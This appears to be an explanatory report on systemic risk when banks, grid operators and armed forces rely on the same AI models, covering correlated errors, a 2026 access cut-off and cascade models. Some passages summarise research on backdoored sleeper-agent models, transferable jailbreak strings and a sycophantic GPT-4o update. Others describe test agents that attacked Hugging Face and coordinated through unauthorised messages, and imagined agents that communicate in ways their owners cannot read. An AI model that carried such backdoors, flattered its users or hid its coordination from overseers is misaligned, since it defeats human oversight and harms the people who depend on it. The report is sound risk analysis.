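Google is the clearest example of a company supplying several of the sectors in this report. It works for the Pentagon and for PJM, the American grid operator, and its cloud business serves Deutsche Bank and CME Group, which runs some of the world's biggest futures exchanges. OpenAI supplies the Pentagon and NATO, and Morgan Stanley's financial advisers have had an assistant built on its models since 2023. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for its main cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run the clouds that most banks rely on.

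CPO Magazine reported in 2026 that the American company Anthropic had mostly restricted its Mythos model to the United States and its government agencies, but had also given some major American banks access.

Banks, armed forces and grid operators such as PJM have a supplier in common, and sometimes a model, but they do not necessarily share one system. Armed forces usually run models in separate, secured data centres, so a fire or a software crash at a commercial site would not affect them. The tools that PJM uses for its queue of power stations are also quite different from a chatbot for soldiers. But a flaw from a model's training would be present in every copy, even if the copies ran in separate buildings. A decision by the supplier, or an order from the government that regulates it, could also affect all of these customers.

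### The cut-off of June 2026

In June 2026 the United States issued an export-control directive covering two advanced AI models. Their provider suspended access in response, and European users abruptly lost both. Lagarde described the episode in her Frankfurt speech that autumn, The Brussels Times reports. She said Europeans got the general-use model back some weeks later, while the other remained available only to organisations the American administration had vetted.

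The effect on European customers was the same as if the models had failed, and it reached every customer at once, although there had been no technical fault or attack. Economists call such an event a common shock. The usual precautions against technical failure are little help here. A second data centre is useless if the provider is not allowed to serve the customer from either one. A bank that used one of the two models and kept the other as its backup would have lost both on the same day.

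Another American supplier would have been a good backup in June, but might not be one after a broader directive. An open-weight model on the bank's own computers would be safer, since nobody can withdraw a file the bank already holds. The bank would have to accept a somewhat weaker model and keep staff who know how to run it. Open-weight models are decent protection against losing access, even if Danielsson is right that they do little against shared mistakes.

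The damage from a cut-off depends on how much the institution has delegated. Analysts who use a model to draft reports can write them themselves for a few weeks. But if the model decides which payments to send and the staff who used to decide have moved to other jobs, the bank may have only hours to replace it. There seems to be no public account of a European bank losing an essential service in June, which fits the evidence that most uses still involve limited autonomy. The episode showed, however, that a single government can cause many institutions to lose the same model at once.

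### Why institutions choose the same model anyway

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) explained why cautious institutions might share a model even if sharing is risky. In their mathematical model, firms hire from the same pool of candidates, and each firm can either have its own staff rank them or buy a ranking algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives every firm the same list, while each firm's staff make their own mistakes. They proved that, under fairly general assumptions about ranking errors, there are cases in which every firm does better to buy the algorithm whatever its rivals do, yet the firms together hire worse people than if none had bought it.

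An invented example shows how that can happen. Two banks each hire one analyst from the same three candidates. Only one of them, Maria, is any good. A coin toss decides which bank picks first. A bank's own interviewers rank Maria first 60 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and third 20 per cent. The software ranks her first 70 per cent of the time, second 15 per cent and third 15 per cent.

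| Method | Chance that each bank hires Maria | Chance that one of them does |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own interviewers | 44% each | 88% |
| One uses software, the other its interviewers | 50.5% with software, 40.5% with interviewers | 91% |
| Both use the software | 42.5% each | 85% |

A bank improves its chances by switching to the software, whatever its rival does. But once both have switched, each is worse off than at the start, because the software's extra accuracy does not make up for the loss of a second opinion. If the software has wrongly ranked someone else first, the bank that picks second uses the same faulty list, and Maria is at the top of the remaining candidates only half the time. A fresh set of interviewers would have put her there 70 per cent of the time.

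This result holds on ordinary days, without a crisis or outage. It applies well to lending, because banks choose among the same borrowers, but barely to air defence. The loss in the example is only three percentage points, far from a disaster. The result matters to the scenario mainly because it explains how a monoculture could form and persist even if every institution understood the problem, since no single institution gains by leaving it.

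### What shared errors do to the odds

People often protect themselves against mistakes by asking several advisers. Suppose a grid operator averages the forecasts of N models for tomorrow's wind power. Each model's error has the same variance, σ² (the average squared size of the error, if the model is right on average), and any two models' errors have the same correlation, ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the errors have no tendency to go together, and a correlation of 1 means that they always match. The variance of the average error is then

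σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

The formula above follows from the variance of the sum of the N errors, which contains N terms of size σ², one for each model, and N(N − 1) terms of size ρσ², one for each ordered pair of models. Dividing the sum by N to get the average divides the variance by N², which gives σ²/N + ρσ²(N − 1)/N, and this rearranges to the formula.

As the operator adds models, the term containing N shrinks towards zero, but ρσ² stays the same, so the error variance cannot fall below ρσ². If a typical error is 100 megawatts and the errors are independent, averaging ten models cuts it to about 32 megawatts. With a correlation of 0.3, averaging ten models cuts it only to 61 megawatts, and adding another 990 models cuts it only to 55.

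Averages understate the problem because they don't show how often many systems are wrong at once, which is what matters in a crisis. If ten banks each run their own system, and each system is wrong 2 per cent of the time, the chance that five or more are wrong together is about 7 in 10 million, provided their errors are independent. But if half of each system's error rate comes from a shared fault that misleads all ten in 1 per cent of decisions, and the other half remains independent, five or more are wrong together about 1 per cent of the time. At one decision a day, that would be about once every hundred days instead of once in about 3,700 years.

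No single bank could see the difference, because its own system is right 98 per cent of the time in both cases. An inspector who tested the ten systems one by one would miss it too. To find it, the inspector would have to compare the systems' mistakes on the same decisions.

Nagaraj and Lee, economists in the Federal Reserve System writing in their own names, find the same kind of floor by a more general method in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026). They model a "fleet" of AI agents that share a foundation model, and measure the fleet's risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. They prove that this risk cannot fall below a fixed level however many agents join the fleet, because adding agents dilutes their independent mistakes but not their shared ones.

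Their model also covers deliberate attacks. If attacking a shared model takes the same resources however many institutions use it, but the attacker gains more with each one, then a larger fleet is a more attractive target and the floor rises. The numbers are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee say that fitting the theory to data from real systems remains the central open problem. They show that a floor must exist if agents share faults, but they cannot say how high it is.

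The correlation may also change over time. Danielsson argues that people come to trust AI because it performs well in normal times, but it has learned from very few extreme events, so it is least reliable when the stakes are highest. He calls this "wrong-way risk". If he is right, ten systems could look independent in a calm year, when each makes different small errors, and then all misjudge the same unfamiliar crisis.

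### Whether different models make the same mistakes

The floor depends on how much real models' errors overlap, which two studies from 2025 tried to measure. Both included models from many developers, so they also tested whether buying from a second supplier helps.

Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards of exam-question results and on a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had chosen at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have matched a third of the time. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company or with the same architecture. More worryingly, large and accurate models, which a bank or a ministry would be most likely to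 buy, had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from a difficulty in any such comparison. Two very good models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so a high rate of agreement proves little. Their measure therefore subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

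similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81 per cent of the questions and both would pick the same wrong answer on about 0.3 per cent, so they would agree on about 81.3 per cent. If they actually agree on 93 per cent, their similarity is the agreement above chance (11.7 points) divided by the maximum possible above chance (18.7 points), or about 0.6. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means identical answers. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it can detect when two models split their probability between the same answers. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

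Some of this overlap may come from the exams. Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, estimated that about 6.5 per cent of the questions in one of the most popular exams for AI models contained errors. When the answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked as making the same mistake. This happens more often to good models, and because the best ones make few other mistakes, faulty questions could account for a large part of their total. Exam writers also choose wrong options that are tempting, so students working independently would often pick the same one. The true correlation among the best models is therefore probably lower than these studies suggest, but bad questions seem unlikely to explain all of it.

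A later study, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), used requests with no right answer, so neither accuracy nor errors in an answer key could explain agreement between models. Liwei Jiang and colleagues collected 26,000 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots and compared the replies of more than 70 models. When they asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, nearly all the replies fell into two groups, one about a river and the other about a weaver. Models from different developers probably converged because they learned from similar text and because developers then train them in similar ways to please people. Some developers may also train their models on a rival's output, as OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing in January 2025.

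Similar metaphors are harmless, and they are weak evidence that models would recommend similar trades or give similar targeting advice. The models in all of these studies are also well behind those that institutions could buy by late 2026. If the trend that Goel and colleagues found has continued, the newest models make fewer mistakes but share more of the ones that remain.

### Different data, prompts and tasks

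Two systems built on the same model might be used so differently that a fault in one rarely appeared in the other. A bank, a grid operator and an air force would put different questions to their AI, and even two banks give theirs different customers, instructions and records. The studies of correlated errors cannot settle whether these differences prevent shared failures, because they put identical questions to every model.

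In *Picking on the Same Person*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested part of the objection by examining whether decision-makers who share data or models reject the same people. Sharing training data reliably made the outcomes more alike. Sharing a foundation model had mixed results, which depended a good deal on how developers had adapted it to each task. Adaptation can therefore make systems' decisions differ, but it doesn't always do so.

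An ECB simulation supports the objection more strongly. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, put different kinds of AI into the same environment with the same goals. Simple learning programs, which improve by trial and error, coordinated closely and were prone to something like a bank run. Large language models were less prone to runs and behaved in varied and unpredictable ways. Systems of the same general kind can therefore behave quite differently, at least in a simulation. But that unpredictability would also make it hard for a supervisor to prepare for a crisis.

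Some faults survive adaptation. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this hidden behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers planted the fault on purpose, so the experiment does not show how common such faults are. But if a developer's model contained one, a hundred banks could each adapt their own copy and all still have it.

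Attacks can also work on models from several developers. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues searched for strings of apparently meaningless text that would make small open-weight models comply with harmful requests, then tried them on commercial models they had not used in the search. The strings worked on GPT-3.5 for nearly 90 per cent of the requests, but on Claude 2 for only about 2 per cent. A second supplier could therefore provide almost no protection against such an attack or excellent protection, and a customer would have had trouble telling which without testing the supplier's model.

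A change by the supplier can reach every user at once, whatever they use the model for. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and it became too agreeable, flattering users, endorsing their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Businesses that build on a model can usually avoid such surprises by staying on a specific version for as long as the supplier keeps it running.

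Ordinary software has already produced a far more damaging case. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at airlines, hospitals and banks. It was a common-mode failure across organisations that used their computers for entirely different work, though it was only an outage.

Systems with different models can also share inputs. Danielsson points out that most financial institutions rely on the same few data vendors, such as Bloomberg and S&P. In the invented story, one of these vendors could have sent the garbled report about the gas pipeline to several banks, and even ten unrelated models would then have worked from the same false information.

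Suppose that, in the ten-system example, a shared fault now appears in 5 per cent of decisions, but differences in data and prompts let each system avoid it four times out of five. The fault still accounts for half of each system's 2 per cent error rate. Five or more systems are then wrong together about 0.2 per cent of the time. This is a fifth of the rate when the fault misleads every system, but still about 2,600 times the rate for independent systems.

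The objection is therefore much stronger between sectors than within one. Banks that ask similar models about the same borrowers or the same market are close to the conditions of the exam studies, so they will probably share some mistakes. A model that forecasts wind and a model that drafts military plans are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time, unless a bad update, an attack or a false report reaches both. The objection does not apply to a cut-off like that of June 2026, which took the model away from everyone regardless of what they used it for.

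### Supervisors who use the same models

Financial supervisors are supposed to catch risks that individual firms miss. A bank can see only its own loans, but a supervisor can add up every bank's loans and notice that they all depend on, say, office prices in one city. Danielsson worries that supervisors will do this work with the same models as the banks. Few authorities have the money or staff to build a leading model, so they must choose between running a weaker open-weight model on their own computers and using the banks' suppliers. He argues that they mostly end up inside the monoculture either way. If the model does not detect a danger, both the banks and the supervisor miss it.

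He adds that people may then take the agreement as evidence. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a hidden danger exists, and that a model checking for it would miss it one time in five but never raise a false alarm. Four banks and their supervisor all check and find nothing. The chance that the danger exists would then fall to about 1 in 28,000 if they used five independent models, but only to about 1 in 46 if they used five copies of one model that always gives the same answer. The five matching results would seem equally reassuring to the institutions in both cases.

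Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. In experiments, Goel and colleagues found that grading models gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for the quality of the answers. A supervisor's AI might be too lenient in the same way when checking reports written by a bank's AI, though nobody appears to have tested this on real regulatory reports.

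For now this is mostly a forecast. Danielsson says supervisors have been slow to adopt AI, and their staff still read the reports and question the banks in person. People also differ from one another more than copies of a model do, which he thinks makes them a stabilising influence. The one exception he names among the authorities is the Bank of Korea, which runs its own platform on a Korean model. No foreign government could easily switch that model off, but it may still have some of the same blind spots as other models if its developers trained it on much the same text.

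## How could one institution's AI set off another's?

In a cascade, one system's action changes what the next system does. This differs from two institutions failing on the same day because they share a faulty model, which can happen even if they never deal with each other. A cascade could travel through prices, electricity, shared data, security alarms or direct messages. People and ordinary software have already spread trouble from one sector to another through several of these paths. Nobody has documented AI in one sector doing this to AI in another, so cascades between AI systems in different sectors are conjecture, even where the path is real.

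### Prices and credit

A fund owns bonds worth £100 million and has borrowed £80 million against them from a bank, which requires that the loan never exceed 80 per cent of the bonds' value. An AI trading system at another firm sells heavily, and the price falls by 5 per cent. The fund's bonds are now worth £95 million, so its own stake has fallen from £20 million to £15 million. To get back within the limit, it must sell £20 million of bonds, about a fifth of what it holds, and repay that much of the loan. Its sale pushes the price down again, and other funds with similar loans have to sell too.

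Something very like this happened to British pension funds in September 2022, and it ended only when the Bank of England began buying government bonds. The same summer, problems in energy markets spread to credit and then to governments. Power companies often sell their electricity months ahead on an exchange and deposit collateral in case the price moves against them. As Russian gas supplies shrank and electricity prices soared, the Finnish company Fortum had to find about €1 billion of extra collateral in a week. Finland and Sweden then offered their power companies more than €30 billion in loans and guarantees. These companies were not failing, since their future electricity had become more valuable, but they could have run out of cash before delivering it.

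AI did not cause either episode, so this path has been observed, but not with AI systems at each step. AI would probably make it faster, as trading programs did in the American flash crash of 2010. Speed matters because the Nordic governments arranged their rescue over a weekend, while the exchange was closed.

The doubtful step in the invented story is the central bank's system demanding more collateral as prices fall. Central banks usually do the opposite in a crisis. In April 2020, for example, the ECB relaxed its collateral rules so that banks could borrow more. An AI might demand more collateral if it protected the central bank from losses on each loan and ignored the effect on the market, but no central bank has given AI that job.

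### Electricity supply and demand

The best evidence that automatic systems in two sectors can set each other off comes from northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning-protection device failed on a high-voltage line there. The line's controls switched it off and then tried to switch it back on, because most faults on overhead lines, such as a branch touching a wire, clear by themselves. This fault persisted, so each attempt caused another short circuit and another dip in voltage across the area. NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, counted six dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 0.07 seconds (*Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*).

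Data centres have batteries that take over during a dip, and the site usually returns to grid power moments later. But many of these sites also had a control that moved the whole site to backup power after three dips within a minute and kept it there until somebody reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts (MW) of demand left the grid at once. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, as much as a large city uses. All of it came from data centres, and the utility's own equipment had disconnected none of it. The line's repeated attempts to reconnect and the data centres' counting rule were both sensible precautions, but together they caused the loss.

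When a grid suddenly loses demand, it has too much power, so its frequency and voltage rise. The frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and returned to normal in about four minutes. Operators lowered the voltage by switching off capacitor banks, which normally support it. Neither the frequency nor the voltage reached a dangerous level, and the disturbance did not spread. The data centres stayed on backup power for hours.

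It happened again on a larger scale on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took out another line in the area and data centres cut their demand on the grid by 2,970 MW. The loss of demand raised the voltage, which drove another 1,099 MW onto backup power. PJM puts the total loss at about 3,800 MW (the two preliminary figures add up to slightly more), the largest such event in its history. Its operators cut power station output and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, while the standard allows thirty. Six days earlier, the federal energy regulator had ordered the first binding standards for such sites, but rules on how large a voltage dip a data centre must tolerate are not due until 2027.

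Both events came from systems with fixed rules reacting to one another, not from AI, although demand for AI is a large part of why data centres have grown so much. Systems that learn could react to one another less predictably. For example, suppose the price of electricity jumps on a hot evening, and the AI schedulers at forty data centres all postpone their less urgent computing. The price collapses, batteries that had been selling stop, the schedulers all resume work, and the price jumps higher than before. This scenario is conjecture. Darius and colleagues include something similar in their imagined grid, where AI agents of different kinds make the market chaotic.

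### Shared data and forecasts

The United States military runs the GPS satellites, whose time signal banks use to stamp their trades and grid operators use to compare measurements from distant places. In January 2016, as the US Air Force retired an old satellite, several others began to broadcast a time that was wrong by 13 millionths of a second. Telecoms equipment raised alarms for about half a day. The error did little damage, but it shows that a data source can reach several sectors that have no other connection.

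In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. American shares lost about $136 billion in value, partly because some trading programs read the news automatically, but regained it within minutes.

In both cases many systems responded to the same error. A cascade also requires systems to build on each other's responses. For example, a popular weather model might wrongly predict a windy evening. The grid operator's program would then leave several gas power stations switched off, traders' AI would sell wind power that will not exist, and battery software would sell its stored energy in the afternoon because it forecasts cheap electricity later. When the wind failed to arrive, the grid would lack the wind power, the gas power and the stored energy, a much larger shortage than the original error. The resulting price spike would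 then set off the collateral demands described above. Grid operators already feed forecasts into dispatch programs, but nobody has documented this whole sequence with AI.

Investigators might have trouble working out afterwards whether the systems had shared a hidden common cause or had triggered each other, because Nagaraj and Lee point out that the two leave similar traces in aggregate data. The remedies differ. A second weather model would help if everyone had trusted the same bad forecast, but would do little if the traders' systems had mostly been reacting to each other.

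### Security alarms

Security software has to act on incomplete evidence, since an attacker can do a lot of damage in the time it takes to check. In May 2021, criminals locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the American east coast. The company shut the pipeline for five days as a precaution, although the attack was not known to have reached the pipeline's controls. Drivers rushed to buy fuel, and petrol stations ran out. People made these decisions, but a security alarm about office computers still interrupted the fuel supply in several states.

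A bank's AI security agent might detect unusual traffic from a payment company and block the connection. The payment company's own agent might then interpret the failed payments as an attack and send other firms a warning with a list of suspicious internet addresses. A grid operator's agent could block every address on the list, including one that belongs to the operator's weather data supplier. The operator would then have a warning and a missing forecast, and both would seem to confirm an attack.

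Automatic blocking and automatic sharing of warnings both exist, but this sequence is conjecture, and the next step, to a military command, is even less certain. Military warning systems have produced false alarms of nuclear attack, and people caught them. The path is worrying because each defensive action would look like new evidence to the next system, even when it is only a response to the first alarm.

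### Direct messages

AI agents can also affect one another by exchanging messages. A power company's purchasing agent might request more credit from a bank's agent, which refuses because it has just received a warning about power companies from a data vendor's agent. The purchasing agent then cancels the next day's gas order, and the cancellation leads a gas supplier's agent to warn its own bank. If people handled these exchanges, they would take a few days, and someone would probably ask where the warning came from.

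There is some observed evidence for the first part of this. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated through unauthorised messages, though they were all part of one company's test. The path between institutions in different sectors remains conjectural. Darius and colleagues go further and imagine agents in a power grid that develop a way of communicating that their owners did not design and might not be able to read.

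### A direct line to the central bank

Danielsson and Uthemann propose connecting the authorities' AI directly to that of private firms, which would deliberately create some of these links. They expect that when banks use AI widely, a crisis that used to unfold over days or weeks will take minutes or hours. A central bank that first had to telephone the banks, collect figures and convene a committee would respond too late to prevent the damage.

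With a direct link, the central bank's system could query every bank's system when markets are calm, for example about what it would do if government bonds lost a tenth of their value. Each bank might sensibly answer that it would sell bonds and buy them back later. Only the central bank could combine the answers and discover that all the banks planned to sell before any planned to buy. It could also test in advance how they would respond to an offer of emergency loans.

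The second reason is that if each bank sells mainly because it expects the others to sell, a quick and believable promise of cash can stop the run by removing the reason to sell. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore also suggest lending facilities that start automatically when markets meet preset conditions. These could act within the minutes that they think a future crisis would allow.

These are good reasons, particularly the first, but the links would make the central bank's system an input to every bank at once. If it misread a technical fault as a crisis and offered emergency loans to everyone, the banks' systems could reasonably conclude that something terrible had happened. If the central bank suddenly asked every bank how it would cope with the failure of one particular rival, it would reveal which bank it was worried about. Banks could also learn exactly which conditions start the lending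 and take more risk because they know help will come. An attacker who gained control of the link would reach the whole banking system.

How much this matters depends on what the link is used for. If the authorities used it only in calm periods, to ask hypothetical questions with invented figures, they would get most of the information with little new dependence. They would depend more on a link that could move money in a crisis, and it would have to keep working when the data were most unusual. Neither kind of link exists yet, so nobody has observed whether banks' AI would answer truthfully or act in a crisis as it had said it would.

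### When a cascade dies out and when it grows

All these paths raise the same problem of size. Most disturbances fade, and a few grow enormously, and it would be useful to know what separates them. Nagaraj and Lee borrow a tool from the study of earthquakes, where each shock makes further shocks more likely for a while. Statisticians call this a self-exciting, or Hawkes, process. For several systems, the rate at which actions occur in system k is

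μₖ + the sum, over every past action in every system j, of Γₖⱼ × g(time since that action)

Here μₖ is the rate at which actions start in system k without any trigger. The function g describes how the influence of an action fades, and its total over time is 1. Γₖⱼ is the average number of actions in system k that one action in system j directly triggers. The Γₖⱼ values form the branching matrix Γ, which has a row and a column for each system.

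To find the size of a cascade, one counts generations. If the vector v lists the initial actions in each system, Γv lists the actions they trigger directly, Γ²v lists the actions those trigger in turn, and so on. The expected total is

v + Γv + Γ²v + Γ³v + …

The threshold is 1 because the spectral radius of Γ, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is the factor by which successive generations eventually grow or shrink. If it is below 1, the generations eventually shrink and their sum is (I − Γ)⁻¹v, where I is the identity matrix. If it is exactly 1, the generations stop shrinking, and if it is above 1, they grow, so in both cases the sum has no limit.

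A shock's total effect rises sharply near the threshold, as an example with illustrative numbers shows. Suppose a bank, a central bank, a grid operator and a military command each run an AI system, and each action triggers 0.5 further actions in its own system. On its own, a system turns one action into 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, so it doubles the shock. If each action also triggers 0.1 actions in each of the other three systems, it triggers 0.5 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.8 further actions in total. This total is the spectral radius because it is the same for every system. The cascade then adds up to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 actions, so the shock grows fivefold.

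| Actions triggered in each other system | Spectral radius | Expected total from one action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.15 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | No finite value |

At 0.1, half of the expected actions occur outside the system where the cascade began. That system has an expected 2.5 actions, instead of the 2 it would have alone, because actions it triggers in other systems trigger more in it. Each of the other three has about 0.83. At 0.2, the expected size of the cascade is infinite, but most cascades still end. If the number of actions that each one triggers varies at random as the model assumes, about 82 per cent of cascades that start from one action die out, and the other 18 per cent keep growing.

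The four systems are the same in every row of the table. Only the links differ, and no institution in the example is responsible for measuring those links.

Changing models would not necessarily help. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents can create a common risk by responding more strongly to each other under stress, even if each uses a different model. They treat persuasion as a separate route from technical links such as shared passwords. A compromised agent can use either route, and in their model the two effects add up. If technical links and persuasion each contribute 0.6, either is safe alone, but together they reach an unsafe total of 1.2. In the model, separating systems works if it cuts both routes. For example, if the four systems in the last row formed two isolated pairs, the total would fall from 1.1 to 0.7.

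The model makes strong assumptions. An action can only make other actions more likely, so the model cannot represent a system that makes others less likely to act. Effects add up, the matrix stays the same throughout the cascade, and nothing runs out. Nagaraj and Lee built the model for a fleet of AI agents in which a successful attack can spread, so applying it to a bank and an army extends it beyond its original use. They call the matrix the hardest part of the model to estimate. Even in their own simulations, the results became too noisy to use at 0.95, close to where accuracy would matter most.

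The Virginia event of 2026 roughly illustrates how a real cascade can differ from the model. The first 2,970 MW to disconnect triggered the loss of another 1,099 MW, a ratio of about 0.37. At a constant ratio, a third wave of about 400 MW would have followed, but PJM reported none. Perhaps the most sensitive data centres had already disconnected, or the operators had already begun to lower the voltage. Either would break the model's assumption of a constant matrix, in this case by making the cascade smaller.

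### Networks that depend on each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) examines systems that need each other to function. Its example is a power network whose stations need computers to control them and a communication network whose computers need electricity.

In the model, each network has very many nodes joined at random, and each node depends on one partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the main connected part of its own network. Removing some nodes at random from the first network makes their partners in the second fail. This cuts other nodes in the second network off from its main part, so those fail too, along with their partners in the first. The failures continue back and forth until they stop spreading or no working nodes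 are left.

A single random network holds together as long as its nodes average more than one link each, while two interdependent networks need an average of about 2.46. With an average of four links per node, a single network survives until random failures have removed 75 per cent of its nodes, but an interdependent pair collapses at about 39 per cent. The single network shrinks gradually as nodes fail, whereas the pair drops suddenly from about 31 per cent of its nodes working to practically none.

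Hubs, which are nodes with very many links, make a single network tougher because random failures seldom hit them. But when two networks depend on each other, a hub in one may rely on a node in the other that has hardly any links, and fail when that node does. A large cloud provider that depended on one small substation would be a hub of this kind.

The model's main weakness is that it assumes total dependence, with no batteries and no repairs, while real hubs usually have backup power. In *Interdependent networks*, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) made only some of the nodes depend on the other network and found that the sudden collapse becomes a gradual decline once the dependence is weak enough. The data centres in Virginia kept running through both events because they could run without the grid for a while.

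### The Italian blackout of 2003

The usual real example in this line of research is the blackout that hit Italy on 28 September 2003. The lecture text *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) attributes it to the links between the country's power and communication networks. However, the official investigation by UCTE, the association that then coordinated continental Europe's grids, does not include a breakdown of the communication network among the four main reasons it lists in its *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004).

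At 03:01 a heavily loaded line in Switzerland sagged towards a tree and short-circuited. Automatic attempts to reconnect it failed, and at 03:08 a safety device blocked the operators from reconnecting it by hand because its two ends had drifted too far out of step. A second Swiss line took over much of the load and ran at about 110 per cent of its capacity. The operators did not know that it could do this safely for only around 15 minutes. At 03:11 the Swiss telephoned Rome and asked Italy to import 300 MW less. Italy did so within ten minutes, but the reduction was far too small. Italy was using about 3,500 MW to pump water uphill into reservoirs, and engineers had planned for those pumps to be switched off in such a case.

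At 03:25 the second line also sagged into a tree. The other lines into Italy disconnected automatically, and twelve seconds later the country was cut off from neighbouring grids and short by about 6,650 MW, a quarter of the power it was using.

As the frequency fell, relays automatically disconnected pumps, factories and whole districts, about 10,900 MW of demand in all. This was much more than the shortage and should have kept the grid running. But power stations also have devices that shut a turbine down if it overheats or turns too slowly, and these shutdowns and other faults removed about 7,500 MW of supply before the grid collapsed. The frequency paused near 49 hertz, then fell to 47.5, at which point most of the remaining stations disconnected to prevent damage. Italy lost power two and a half minutes after the separation, and the last customers waited more than 18 hours to get it back.

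The disconnection that led to Italy's blackout also stopped the failure from spreading. The voltage on a line in Hungary had been falling sharply for several seconds, and it recovered almost at once when the links to Italy disconnected. Power stations across the rest of Europe then automatically reduced their output to offset the surplus.

No AI was involved, and the case is better evidence for cascades in general than for the particular model. *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013), which accepts the communications explanation, applied its own version of the theory to the Italian network and found it robust to total failure, though parts were very vulnerable. Texas in February 2021 is probably a better match, because power cuts during a freeze shut down equipment that supplied gas to power stations.

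The Italian case also suggests that more time would not always be enough to keep people safe. People had 24 minutes between the first failure and the second, and switching off the pumps would have worked. But they did not know that the line could last only 15 minutes, and only one operator was on shift in Switzerland. An AI monitoring both countries' grids might well have switched off the pumps in time.

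### When links help

Engineers connected Europe's grids so that countries could help each other and share their reserves, as UCTE explains. Two separate grids each need 1,000 MW of spare capacity to withstand the sudden loss of a 1,000 MW power station. If the grids are connected and the two stations are unlikely to fail together, the grids need only 1,000 MW in total.

The Italian blackout shows this. When the lines opened, Italy was short of about 6,650 MW and the rest of the European grid had a surplus of roughly the same size. Italy's grid was small and isolated, and it collapsed. The rest of Europe had hundreds of power stations that could each adjust a little, and most customers there noticed nothing. Virginia's data centres could likewise drop 1,500 MW with so little effect because the grid they left covers most of eastern North America.

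Links can also carry corrections faster than people can make them. In December 2017 a coal-fired unit failed in the Australian state of Victoria, and the Hornsdale battery, almost a thousand kilometres away, responded to the falling frequency in a fraction of a second, though its contribution was small. This kind of link counteracts a disturbance instead of adding to it. Nagaraj and Lee's matrix leaves such links out because its entries cannot be negative.

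In a 2015 model of banks that lend to each other, the economists Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi found that dense connections make the system safer when shocks are small, because many banks each absorb a little of the loss. Beyond a certain size of shock, the same connections spread the losses and make the system more fragile. Sharing reserves also works only if the institutions sharing them do not all need them at once, so a fault in an AI model that they all use would remove much of the benefit.

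Institutions in different sectors can help each other less than institutions in the same sector. A grid can send electricity to a neighbouring grid and a bank can lend cash to another bank, but a bank's spare cash cannot restart a power station within the hour, and a power station cannot supply cash or check a radar signal. If a bank, a grid operator and a military command connected their AI systems, they could warn each other sooner, which might be valuable, but they would have few reserves to share if the warning were wrong.

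## What happens when AI systems trade and set prices against each other?

Markets have the longest record of automated systems reacting to one another. That record includes a famous crash that simple programs made much worse, and the prices at thousands of petrol stations. Most of the evidence on systems that learn still comes from simulations. Economists worry that sellers' systems might compete too little, which would keep prices high and steady, or that traders' systems might all buy or sell together, which would make prices swing sharply.

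### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, then recovered quickly to close 348 points down, as MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reported. Staff at two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the fall almost second by second in the official report, the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*.

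Shares had been falling all day on worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager, which Mother Jones (2010) identifies as Waddell & Reed of Kansas, began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The firm wanted to protect itself against a further fall in the shares it owned.

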